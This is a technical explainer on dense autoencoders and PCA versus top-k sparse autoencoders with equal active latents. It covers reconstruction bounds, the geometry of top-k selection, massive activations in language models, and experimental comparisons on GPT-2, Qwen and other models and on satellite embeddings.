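# Dense autoencoders and top-k sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents: reconstruction and interpretability

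## What are the two autoencoders, and what does "the same latent budget" mean?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from an intermediate set of numbers, called its code. The first half, the encoder, takes an input vector x with d coordinates and computes the code, in which each number is a latent. The second half, the decoder, turns the latents into x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both halves to minimize the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between x and x̂, averaged over many inputs. The input can be an image, with one coordinate per pixel, or, as in most recent research, an internal vector that a language model computes while processing text.

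An autoencoder whose code is as long as its input could copy the input, so both models restrict the code. A dense autoencoder has few latents and uses all of them for every input. A top-k sparse autoencoder has many latents but lets only a few be nonzero for any one input. The claim at issue is that, with the same number of nonzero latents per input, the sparse autoencoder retains more information about the input and has latents that are easier to interpret.

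### The two models as formulas

The dense autoencoder has k latents, with k smaller than d. In its simplest form both halves are linear:

z = W_enc(x − b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z is the code, W_enc is a k × d matrix, W_dec is a d × k matrix, and b is an offset, typically near the mean of the data. Each latent's value multiplies one column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. The reconstruction is b plus the sum of these k scaled directions. Because the directions are fixed, the reconstruction lies in the same k-dimensional slice of the space for every input.

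Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the best such slice. It takes the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which the remaining variation is largest, and so on until it has k directions. No linear autoencoder with k latents can have a lower squared error, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, notes. Experimenters therefore often run PCA instead of training a dense autoencoder. This slightly favors the sparse autoencoder in the comparison, since a dense autoencoder with nonlinear layers can have a lower error than PCA at the same k.

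The top-k model has n latents, where n, the width, is much larger than k and usually larger than d as well. Its encoder computes all n values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Suppose n is 6, k is 2, and the encoder's raw values for some input are 0.3, 2.1, −0.4, 0.9, 1.7 and 0.1. After the selection, the code is 0, 2.1, 0, 0, 1.7, 0, and the reconstruction is b plus 2.1 times the second decoder direction plus 1.7 times the fifth. Another input may activate a different pair of latents. The latents that are active for an input form its support, and the n decoder directions together form the dictionary. The selection is the only nonlinear step, so for inputs that share a support, the model behaves like a linear autoencoder with k latents. Each support has a different linear autoencoder.

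### From images to language models

Makhzani and Frey introduced the top-k rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014) to learn good features for classifying images. They used handwritten digits, photographs of toys, and small patches of natural scenes. Earlier sparse methods combined penalties, sampling steps and special activation functions, and Makhzani and Frey tested how well sparsity worked alone. On the digits and toys, the top-k autoencoder beat several standard methods of the time. Changing k also changed what the latents for digits represented, from small local fragments at k = 100 to longer strokes at k = 40.

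Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent, took up sparse autoencoders for a different reason, which is that many single neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other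 three, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom present together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the assumption that the number of active features (k) is far smaller than the number of neurons (d), which is in turn far smaller than the total number of features (n). A typical top-k autoencoder has the same proportions.

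Reconstruction also depends on how the features are decoded. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two sparse features that share a single dimension. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, a simple nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer.

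Researchers disagree about whether real networks work like this, and the disagreement grew in the autumn of 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata), an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the puzzling neurons of an early image model, and blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a current language model have a single or clearly dominant function, though some have several unrelated ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that neurons are as sparse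 a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

These results weaken the case for replacing neurons with sparse latents. They are less relevant to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to, where many sparse autoencoders are applied. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition among the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream. An experiment could still find that a top-k model reconstructs a given set of vectors better than a dense one, or that it doesn't.

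Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU encoder instead of top-k and added an L1 penalty to the squared error in the training objective. The penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the latents. It drives small latents to zero, as intended, but also reduces the latents that should be large. For a single latent z whose decoder direction has length 1 and whose correct value is a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. With a = 3 and λ = 1, the latent is 2.5. The reconstruction then includes too little of the right direction, an effect known as shrinkage.

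Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with the top-k rule and trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. Top-k lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly, whereas L1 requires choosing λ, training, and then counting the active latents, which makes comparing models tedious. Top-k also has no penalty to cause shrinkage. To check this, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the set of active latents, then searched for the nonzero values that gave the lowest error. The values tended to rise in the L1 models but not in the top-k models. This correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two kinds of model, so shrinkage cannot fully explain why top-k reconstructs better.

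In a small experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared two sparse autoencoders on vectors from an artificial network. The top-k model had an error of 0.00031 with about 13 active latents, and the L1 model had an error of 0.00309 with about 15. The vectors had only eight coordinates, so a dense autoencoder with eight latents could have copied them perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how sparse autoencoders compare with dense ones.

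Many papers use "standard SAE" (SAE for sparse autoencoder) to mean a plain sparse model, as opposed to the variant they propose. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) use the phrase for a top-k model with n = 4d and k = 64, and their dense comparison is PCA with 64 components. A reader who takes "standard" to mean "dense" will get the result backwards. "Dense" can also describe individual latents inside a sparse autoencoder. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses it for latents that are active on more than a tenth of inputs, whereas in a dense autoencoder every latent is in use on every input.

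### Measuring what the reconstruction loses

A raw squared error means little without knowing how spread out the data are. The usual remedy is to divide by the error of the laziest possible guess, the mean x̄ of the data. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. For example, the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have mean (0, 0). Their squared distances from it are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which average 5. PCA with one component keeps only the horizontal coordinate, so it reconstructs the first two points exactly and returns (0, 0) for the other two. The squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5, so the FVU is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − FVU, which is 0.9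 here.

The same example shows a weakness of the score. The model has lost two of the four points completely, but the score is still 0.1 because those points lie close to the mean. Something similar happens in real language models, where a single direction can carry nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan trained top-k models on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of it unexplained outside the one dominant direction. When a paper reports that a code "retains more information", it usually means that the code has a lower FVU. Such a code explains more of the variance but may not be more useful.

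### What to hold equal

"The same budget" could refer to several quantities. The numbers below are for GPT-2, an older language model whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, and use the same width and k as Delisle and Tan.

| Quantity | Dense autoencoder | Top-k autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input (k) | 64 | 64 |
| Width | 64 | 3,072 |
| Weights in encoder and decoder | 98,304 | 4,718,592 |
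| Contents of a stored code | 64 values | 64 values, and which latents they belong to |

In the claim under study, the first row is the same for both autoencoders and the others can differ. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on vectors that two models compute for points on the Earth's surface. It compares PCA with 16 components to sparse models with 1,024 latents, of which about 16 are active. The count is approximate because some of the sparse models let the number of active latents vary from input to input, so only the average can match.

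Fixing k makes sense if the main limit is how many latents a person can inspect. Someone who wants to know how a model represents one particular sentence has 64 active latents to look at with either autoencoder. But fixing k does not equalize model size or storage. The top-k model in the table has 48 times as many weights, and its code takes more bits to store because it must also record which latents are active.

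Fixing k also doesn't limit the width n. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors even between two sparse models of different widths, since a wider model has a looser bottleneck. In the extreme case they give, an autoencoder with unlimited width and k = 1 could reserve a separate latent for every possible input and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. A low error at fixed k is therefore weak evidence unless the width is also reported.

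If the two models instead have the same width n, the comparison reverses. The dense model can use every code with k nonzero latents, as well as codes with more, so its best attainable error is no higher than the sparse model's. Once n reaches the input dimension d, the dense model can copy its input exactly.

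## Why can k latents chosen from many hold more than k fixed latents?

A dense autoencoder with a linear decoder places all its reconstructions in one flat space of k dimensions (a line if k is 1, a plane if k is 2), while a top-k autoencoder can use a different one for each input. In both models, the values of the latents determine the position within a space. In the top-k model, the choice of latents provides extra information by also determining which space is used.

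### The best that k fixed latents can do

The encoder of a dense autoencoder can have any number of layers, but its output only selects a point in the flat space. The best possible reconstruction of x is therefore the nearest point in that space, and the smallest possible error is the squared distance from x to that point.

To find the best flat space, describe it by k directions u₁, …, u_k, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from x to the space is

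‖x − b‖² − (u₁·(x − b))² − … − (u_k·(x − b))²

The best b is the mean of the data. Averaged over the data, the first term is then the total variance, and each of the others is the variance along one direction. The error is lowest when the k directions capture as much variance as possible, and the first k principal components do exactly that. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along all d components, every dense autoencoder with a linear decoder has

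FVU ≥ 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

This result is a form of a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936. It holds for any encoder, but not for a decoder with several nonlinear layers, which can produce a curved surface instead of a flat one. Models with that kind of decoder, such as those in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), need a separate comparison.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates the bound on 64-coordinate vectors from a model called AlphaEarth. PCA with 16 components explained 69.6% of the variance. Independent component analysis, which looks for 16 statistically independent components, explained the same share because it spans the same flat space as PCA. Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds each vector only by adding parts, explained 68.4%. Three kinds of sparse autoencoder with about 16 active latents each explained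 more than 93%, which no method confined to one 16-dimensional flat space could have done on those data.

A dense linear autoencoder usually reaches its bound in training. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that its error has essentially one minimum, at the PCA solution. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle, where some direction still lowers the error, so training has no worse local minimum to get stuck in. The minimum is unique only up to a mixing of the latents. Any invertible k × k matrix can be applied to the code, and the decoder can apply its inverse, without changing the reconstruction. Baldi and Hornik expected trained networks to end up with a rather random-looking mixture in which all the latents contribute about equally. The latents of a top-k model cannot be mixed freely in this way, because mixing would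 change which of them are largest.

### Many flat spaces instead of one

The k decoder directions of each support span a flat space of at most k dimensions. The number of supports is the number of ways to choose k things from n:

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

With n = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 planes. With n = 3,072 and k = 64, the number of subspaces has 134 digits. In signal processing, where this model is much older than sparse autoencoders, such a collection is usually called a union of subspaces. *The Cosparse Analysis Model and Algorithms* (2011) gives the same count for signals that combine k vectors from a dictionary of n.

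*Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) points out that the sum of two vectors in a union of flat spaces generally falls outside the union. For example, if one vector uses latents 2 and 5, and another uses latents 1 and 4, their sum needs four latents. PCA cannot exclude such sums because it uses a single flat space, which contains the sum of any vectors in it. Suppose half the data lie in one plane and half in another that meets it only at the mean. PCA needs four components to reconstruct all the data exactly, even though each input has at most two degrees of freedom. A top-k model needs only k = 2, provided that its encoder can tell the planes apart.

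*Optimal Non-Linear Models for Sparsity and Sampling* (2007) treats the search for a sparse dictionary and the search for a small collection of flat spaces as the same problem. If the data lie in l spaces of dimension k, a dictionary of l × k directions is enough, because each space can have its own k directions. A dictionary of width 3,072 with k = 64 therefore has room for 48 unrelated spaces. The other supports, nearly all of the 134-digit total, recombine the same 3,072 directions, so they are useful only if the data also combine those directions in many ways. Most of them would be of little use if the data came from a few hundred unrelated 64-dimensional spaces. But if a language model represents a sentence by adding up a few features from a long list, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, new combinations appear all the time and the recombined spaces fit the data.

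### Three directions in a plane

The smallest example in which the top-k model wins needs only two coordinates. Take three vectors of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each input is one of the three vectors, chosen with equal probability and multiplied by a positive strength s. The data then form a three-armed star with its mean at the origin. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997) plotted data of this sort, with three main axes in two dimensions, to illustrate codes with more directions than the input has coordinates.

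A dense autoencoder with one latent must use a single line through the star for every input. For any such line, the squared cosines of its angles to u₁, u₂ and u₃ add up to 3/2, so the line captures half of the total variance and the FVU is 0.5.

Let the top-1 autoencoder have width 3 and zero offset, with u₁, u₂ and u₃ as both its encoder rows and its decoder directions. The encoder's value for each latent is the dot product of the input with that latent's vector. This is s for the vector that generated the input and −s/2 for the other two, so the right latent always has the largest value, and that value equals the strength. The table gives the numbers for s = 2, with a dense latent that follows the horizontal axis.

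| Input | Encoder values | Code after top-1 | Top-1 reconstruction | Dense reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2u₂ = (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 0) |
| 2u₃ = (−1, −1.73) | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) | (−1, 0) |

The top-1 reconstruction is exact for every input, so its FVU is 0. The dense model returns the same point for the second and third inputs, so its code can't distinguish them. Its squared errors are 0, 3 and 3, which average 2, half of the inputs' squared length of 4. The dense model would need a second latent to match the sparse model's single active one.

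The star suits the top-1 model perfectly, but the model gains something even on data with no arms at all. Spread the inputs evenly around a circle, where PCA with one component again keeps 50% of the variance. Give the top-1 model n evenly spaced directions. Every input is then within 180/n degrees of the nearest direction, and the average share of variance retained is

½ + ½ · sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)

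This is 50% for two opposite directions, 71% for three, 91% for six and 98% for twelve. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, illustrate the same effect with drawings of three lines in a plane, which are a restrictive model, and a hundred lines, which pass close to almost every point. So a sparse model can beat PCA either because its directions match the way the data arose or because it has enough directions that one is usually close to each data point. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a model with twelve latents retains 98% of the circle even though the circle has no features to discover.

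Lewicki and Sejnowski (2000) support the first reason in *Learning Overcomplete Representations*. They trained dictionaries with more directions than the data has coordinates, and argued that these can approximate the distribution of the data better and so encode it more efficiently.

### The best top-k model never does worse than PCA

The three-latent model above fails if the strength can be negative. For the input −2u₁, the encoder values are −2, 1 and 1, so the latent that should be active has the lowest value. Adding three latents with the opposite directions, −u₁, −u₂ and −u₃, fixes this. Pairing each direction with its opposite in this way also proves that, at equal k, the best top-k model is at least as good as PCA if it has 2k or more latents.

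Let v₁, …, v_k be the first k principal components, b the mean, and a_j = v_j·(x − b) the coordinate of x along v_j. PCA reconstructs x as b + a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k. Now give a top-k model two latents for each component:

1. The positive latent has v_j as its encoder row and as its decoder direction, so its raw value is a_j.
2. The negative latent has −v_j in both places, so its raw value is −a_j.
3. Unless a_j is zero, one value of each pair is positive and the other is negative. Exactly k of the 2k values are therefore positive, and the top-k rule keeps those.
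4. If a_j is positive, the decoder adds a_j v_j. If a_j is negative, the decoder adds (−a_j)(−v_j), which is also a_j v_j.

The reconstruction is the same as PCA's. For example, with k = 2 and coordinates of 1.5 and −0.7, the raw values are 1.5, −1.5, −0.7 and 0.7. The model keeps 1.5 and 0.7, and the decoder restores the minus sign by multiplying 0.7 by −v₂. A coordinate of exactly zero doesn't change this, because both of its latents contribute nothing. If the width is more than 2k, the spare latents can have encoder weights of zero, so they also contribute nothing. The proof also covers top-k models that set any negative values they keep to zero, since every value kept here is positive or zero.

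For k = 64, a width of 128 is enough to match PCA, and researchers typically use thousands of latents. So if a top-k model of ordinary width has a higher error than PCA at the same k, on the data that both were fitted to, better weights exist for that architecture, and training didn't find them or was optimizing a different objective. An additional term in the training objective can pull the weights away from the lowest error. Latents can also die, meaning that they are no longer active on any input, which reduces the width that the model uses. On fresh data, the larger model may also have a higher error because it has overfitted.

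Training failures are more plausible here than in the dense case, because Baldi and Hornik's result about the single minimum covers linear networks and the top-k rule isn't linear. Picking the best k directions from a given dictionary is also NP-complete, as Fletcher and colleagues note, so nobody expects a fast method that always solves it. A top-k encoder makes its choice with one matrix multiplication and a sort. The proof still holds because its construction uses only that simple encoder. The three-armed star shows that the best top-k model can also be strictly better, by an amount that depends on the data.

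### How much information the support can carry

Every code of a dense autoencoder has the same support, so the support carries no information about the input. In a top-k model the support can be any of C(n, k) sets, so it carries at most log₂ C(n, k) bits. In the three-vector example that is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For n = 3,072 and k = 64 it is about 444 bits, or roughly 7 per active latent. Listing the 64 latents one at a time would take log₂ 3,072 ≈ 11.6 bits each, or 741 in total, but their order is irrelevant, and ignoring it removes nearly 300 bits.

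Some of the 444 bits only make up for missing signs, since a dense latent can be positive or negative, while the active latents of a top-k model are typically all positive. In the construction that copies PCA, the support records only the signs of the k coordinates. Subtracting one bit per active latent for the sign leaves about 380 bits.

The model would reach 444 bits only if all supports were equally likely, which would make every latent active on 1 input in 48, or 2.1% of the time. Trained models don't meet this condition. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies latents that are active on more than 10% of inputs, at least about five times that rate. If a latent is nearly always active, knowing that it is active gives little information. If 32 of the 64 active latents were the same for every input, only the other 32 would involve a choice, and the maximum would fall to about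 252 bits. Latents that tend to be active together have a similar effect, because knowing whether one is active helps predict whether the other is. If all 3,072 latents came in inseparable pairs, the support would be a choice of 32 pairs from 1,536, which is about 221 bits.

Bits in the support don't translate directly into lower error, but Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit on how much they can help. Their theorem concerns Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, which is the least favourable case for any method that relies on structure. For every dictionary of n directions, and even with the best possible choice of k of them for each input,

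FVU ≥ C(n, k)^(−2/(d − k)) · (k/d)^(k/(d − k)) · (1 − k/d)

For d = 768, n = 3,072 and k = 64, the three factors are about 0.42, 0.80 and 0.92, so at least 30% of the variance stays unexplained. PCA with 64 components leaves 92% unexplained on the same data, because it keeps only 64 of 768 directions of equal variance. A second version of the theorem replaces log₂ C(n, k) with the entropy of the chosen subspace, which is the information the choice actually carries. For the paired latents, this entropy is 221 bits, and the minimum unexplained variance rises from 30% to 47%.

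These are lower limits on the error, and a real model may not get near them, but a simple model achieves a good part of the gain. It has a positive and a negative latent for each of the 768 coordinates, for a width of 1,536, and keeps the 64 largest values, so it stores the 64 coordinates furthest from zero in each input. On Gaussian data, those hold about 39% of the variance, compared with 8% for any 64 coordinates fixed in advance. The best top-k model of width 3,072 must therefore retain between 39% and 70%. On real vectors from GPT-2, Delisle and Tan reduced the FVU outside the dominant direction from 0.54 to 0.36 just by choosing 64 principal components separately for each input.

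With a large enough dictionary, the choice of latents could account for nearly all of the reconstruction. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) studies how well k directions can represent an arbitrary vector when the dictionary grows exponentially with the dimension. Its greedy method finds the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts the fitted part, and repeats this on the remainder. Each step multiplies the squared error by about the same factor, so after k steps the error is roughly n^(−2k/d) of the original, where n is the number of directions in the dictionary and d is the dimension. A dictionary this large can therefore approximate any vector sparsely, whatever its origin.

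By the formula, halving the squared error with one active latent in 768 dimensions takes about 2³⁸⁴ directions, far more than a width of a few thousand or even 16 million provides. A sparse autoencoder therefore can't reach a very low error at small k just by covering the space with directions. It can do so only if the data lie close to relatively few flat spaces. A large advantage over PCA at small k and moderate width is thus some evidence that the data have this structure. A modest advantage at k = 64 is weaker evidence, because the Gaussian example shows that selection helps a good deal even when the data have no structure at all.

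Jeong and Kim also distinguish the problem of representing a vector from that of recovering the true components of a signal. In the first problem, no code is the true one, and a good dictionary should have several codes for the same vector with similar errors. The capacity argument therefore gives no reason to think that the latents a model selects are the features that produced the input.

### The geometry of the selection

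The top-k rule divides the space of inputs into regions, one for each set of active latents that occurs. Within each region, the model applies a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant). In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly which shapes the regions can take, using a construction called a power diagram.

The more familiar Voronoi diagram divides a map among sites, such as post offices, by assigning every point to the nearest one. A power diagram also gives each site a weight. It assigns each point to the site with the lowest score, which is the squared distance to the site minus the site's weight. A larger weight gives a site more territory, but the borders remain straight. In a power diagram of order k, each region belongs to a set of k sites and consists of the points for which those k sites have the lowest scores.

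Budd and colleagues proved that the regions of a top-k autoencoder form a power diagram of order k, whose sites are the rows of the encoder matrix. The reason fits on one line. Let w_i be the encoder row of latent i and c_i its constant term, so that the latent's raw value is w_i·x + c_i. If site w_i has weight ‖w_i‖² + 2c_i, then

‖x − w_i‖² − (‖w_i‖² + 2c_i) = ‖x‖² − 2(w_i·x + c_i)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the k sites with the lowest scores are the k latents with the largest values. Conversely, every power diagram of order k is the set of regions of some top-k encoder.

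For the three vectors in the plane, all the weights are equal and the diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram with three wedges of 120 degrees. One arm of the star runs down the middle of each wedge, and the model projects every input in the wedge onto the line through that arm. Two latents tie on the border between wedges, and the reconstruction can jump when an input crosses it. A dense linear autoencoder has a single region, the whole plane, so its reconstruction changes continuously with the input.

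The theorem also shows that C(n, k) overstates the model's flexibility, because the regions can't be adjusted independently. Budd and colleagues show that a diagram of order k is also an ordinary power diagram, in which each region's site is the average of its k encoder rows. With n = 4 and k = 2, there are six possible regions, whose sites are the midpoints of the six pairs of rows. Moving one row moves three of the six sites. Some regions may also be empty. The model that copies PCA has C(2k, k) possible supports, but a latent and its opposite are never both positive, so at most 2^k supports matter, or four of the six when k = 2.

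Sparse autoencoders divide the space into regions, which links them to k-means clustering. K-means sorts data into a chosen number of groups and replaces each input with the average of its group, like an autoencoder that records only which region an input is in. A top-k model also records where in the region the input lies, along k directions, and it can have far more regions than latents. Budd and colleagues show that it generalises k-means in this sense. Suppose that the strengths in the three-armed star are 1 or 3 with equal probability. Three group averages, one at distance 2 along each arm, leave an FVU of 0.2. One dense latent, which records a position but no region, leaves 0.5, and the top-1 model leaves 0.

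Budd and colleagues tested this ordering on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. The top-k autoencoders consistently had a lower error than k-means. A separate PCA within each cluster had an even lower error, but its latents mean something different in each cluster.

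## How large is the reconstruction advantage in experiments?

In theory the best top-k autoencoder never does worse than PCA at the same k, but how much better a trained one does depends on the data. Two papers from November 2026 measured the difference. Delisle and Tan compared top-k models with PCA on vectors from nine language models and found that, outside one dominant direction, PCA left 1.9 to 3.9 times as much variance unexplained. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein made a similar comparison on vectors that summarize satellite images and found ratios of 1.4 to 11.

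### One direction with nearly all the variance

Massive activations make it harder to compare reconstruction errors on a language model. They are enormous values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, and they occur on a small share of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). Early layers produce these values, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from the rest of the text. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have unusually large vectors. Variance is an average of squared distances, so these few tokens dominate it, and the direction in which they stand out becomes the first principal component. That component accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2, 69% in Gemma-2-9B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

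If w is the first component's share of the variance, the FVU is a weighted average of the error along that component and the error everywhere else:

FVU_total = w · FVU_first + (1 − w) · FVU_rest

A top-k model reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and the total FVU is roughly (1 − w) times the FVU of the rest. In Qwen, w is 0.99888, so an autoencoder that leaves 33% of the remaining variance unexplained still has a total FVU of 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.00037 and explains 99.96% of the total variance.

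The same weighting would hide most of the difference between PCA and a top-k model. On GPT-2, PCA with 65 components would explain about 98.3% of the total variance and the top-k model 99.6%. PCA leaves almost four times as much variance unexplained, even though the two percentages look close. Delisle and Tan therefore also report the FVU outside the first component, which they call content FVU.

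Preprocessing can greatly change the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. OpenAI's released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 center and rescale each token's vector before encoding it. For one of these autoencoders, Delisle and Tan measured a content FVU 10.9 times the total FVU on the original vectors, but only 1.03 times on the rescaled ones. Explained-variance figures from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same language model. Total and content FVU also differ in image models, with sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 having a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343.

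### Nine language models with 64 active latents

Delisle and Tan trained each top-k model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, using the residual stream after a middle layer. The width was 4d and k was 64. They compared the result with two versions of PCA:

- Fixed PCA keeps the same 64 components for every token, namely those that come right after the first.
- Adaptive PCA keeps, for each token, the 64 components outside the first with the largest squared coefficients.

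Adaptive PCA is already a sparse code, since different tokens use different components. But it can only choose from PCA's orthogonal directions, whereas the top-k model learns its own directions and can have more of them.

The table gives the content FVU of each method. The last column is the improvement from fixed to adaptive PCA divided by the improvement from fixed PCA to the top-k model. For GPT-2 that is 0.183 / 0.403, or 45%.

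| Model | k as a share of d | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Top-k | Share of gain from choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.5% | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.3% | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 47% |
| GPT-2 | 8.3% | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.1% | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8% | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 28% |
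| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.6% | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 23% |

The top-k model has the lowest error in every row. Its advantage over fixed PCA is largest on GPT-2 (a factor of 3.9) and smallest on Qwen (1.9). Its advantage over adaptive PCA ranges from a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

If anything, the setup favors PCA. All 64 of its coefficients go to the part of the vector that is scored, while the top-k model's 64 active latents must also cover the first component. Because PCA's directions are orthogonal, adaptive PCA also minimizes the error for each token by keeping the largest coefficients, but a top-k encoder isn't guaranteed to choose the best latents.

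The scores in the table come from tokens in the training set, which could make the model with more weights look better than it is. The effect seems small, though, because the top-k models' errors on unseen test text were within 5% of those in the table.

In separate runs on GPT-2, the error fell as k and the width increased. The median content FVU was 0.149 with 64 active latents and width 4d. At the same width, it was 0.183 with 32 active latents and 0.113 with 128. Even the error with 32 was only about half that of adaptive PCA with 64 coefficients. With 64 active latents, halving the width to 2d raised the error to 0.176, and doubling it to 8d lowered the error to 0.131. The factor of 3.9 is therefore specific to one width and one fairly short training run, and wider autoencoders would probably do better.

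The absolute errors are still large. With 64 active latents, the top-k models in the table retain much more of the content variance than PCA does, but they leave between 12% and 32% of it unexplained.

### What the first component costs a top-k model

Qwen is the exception in the table, probably because of massive activations. A top-k model could represent the first component with one latent that points along it, or with two if the component can take either sign. The trained models mostly don't do this. In each of them, between 38 and 106 latents point partly along the first component and reconstruct it together.

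For example, suppose a two-dimensional input is (6, 0) and the dominant direction is the first coordinate. One latent with decoder direction (1, 0) and value 6 reconstructs the input exactly. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 5, also reconstruct it exactly because their second coordinates cancel. The top-k objective doesn't penalize the second solution for using more latents, as long as the total number of active latents stays within k.

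The waste of latents is worst on tokens with massive activations. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents on these tokens were at least slightly aligned with the first component, leaving almost none for the rest of the vector. On ordinary tokens, an average of 3 latents were aligned this way in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen.

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass. They subtract the first component from each vector, train the top-k model on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. On test text this lowered the content error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models. It also made the latents that matter most to the language model much more consistent across training runs. Qwen's results then resemble those of the other models, and fixed PCA leaves 2.8 times as much content variance unexplained as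 the top-k model, compared with 1.9 times without bypass.

The 1.9% of tokens with the largest vectors account for two thirds of Qwen's improvement. The average squared error fell by a factor of eight on these tokens and by 15% on ordinary tokens.

Bypass stores one more number per token, the coefficient of the first component, so part of the gain could come from a larger budget. To check, Delisle and Tan retrained four of the models with k = 63, for 64 numbers in total. Qwen kept 99% of the improvement, and GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68% and 80%.

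Whitening rescales the principal components so that none dominates. On Qwen, at 64 numbers per token, it reduced the content error by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for bypass. But the total error rose to 2.4 times that of the ordinary top-k model.

### Satellite embeddings

Benson and colleagues used vectors from two models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. Each vector summarizes a year of satellite observations of a 10-meter square of land. They trained the autoencoders on data from 100,000 patches of land, and all the scores below are for a test set of about 100,000 other patches.

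The study includes three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with a width of 1,024 and k set to 8, 16 or 32. One uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest latent values across a batch of B inputs, so k is the average number of active latents per input, and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. Matryoshka is a BatchTopK model with an additional training term that requires the first fifth of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own.

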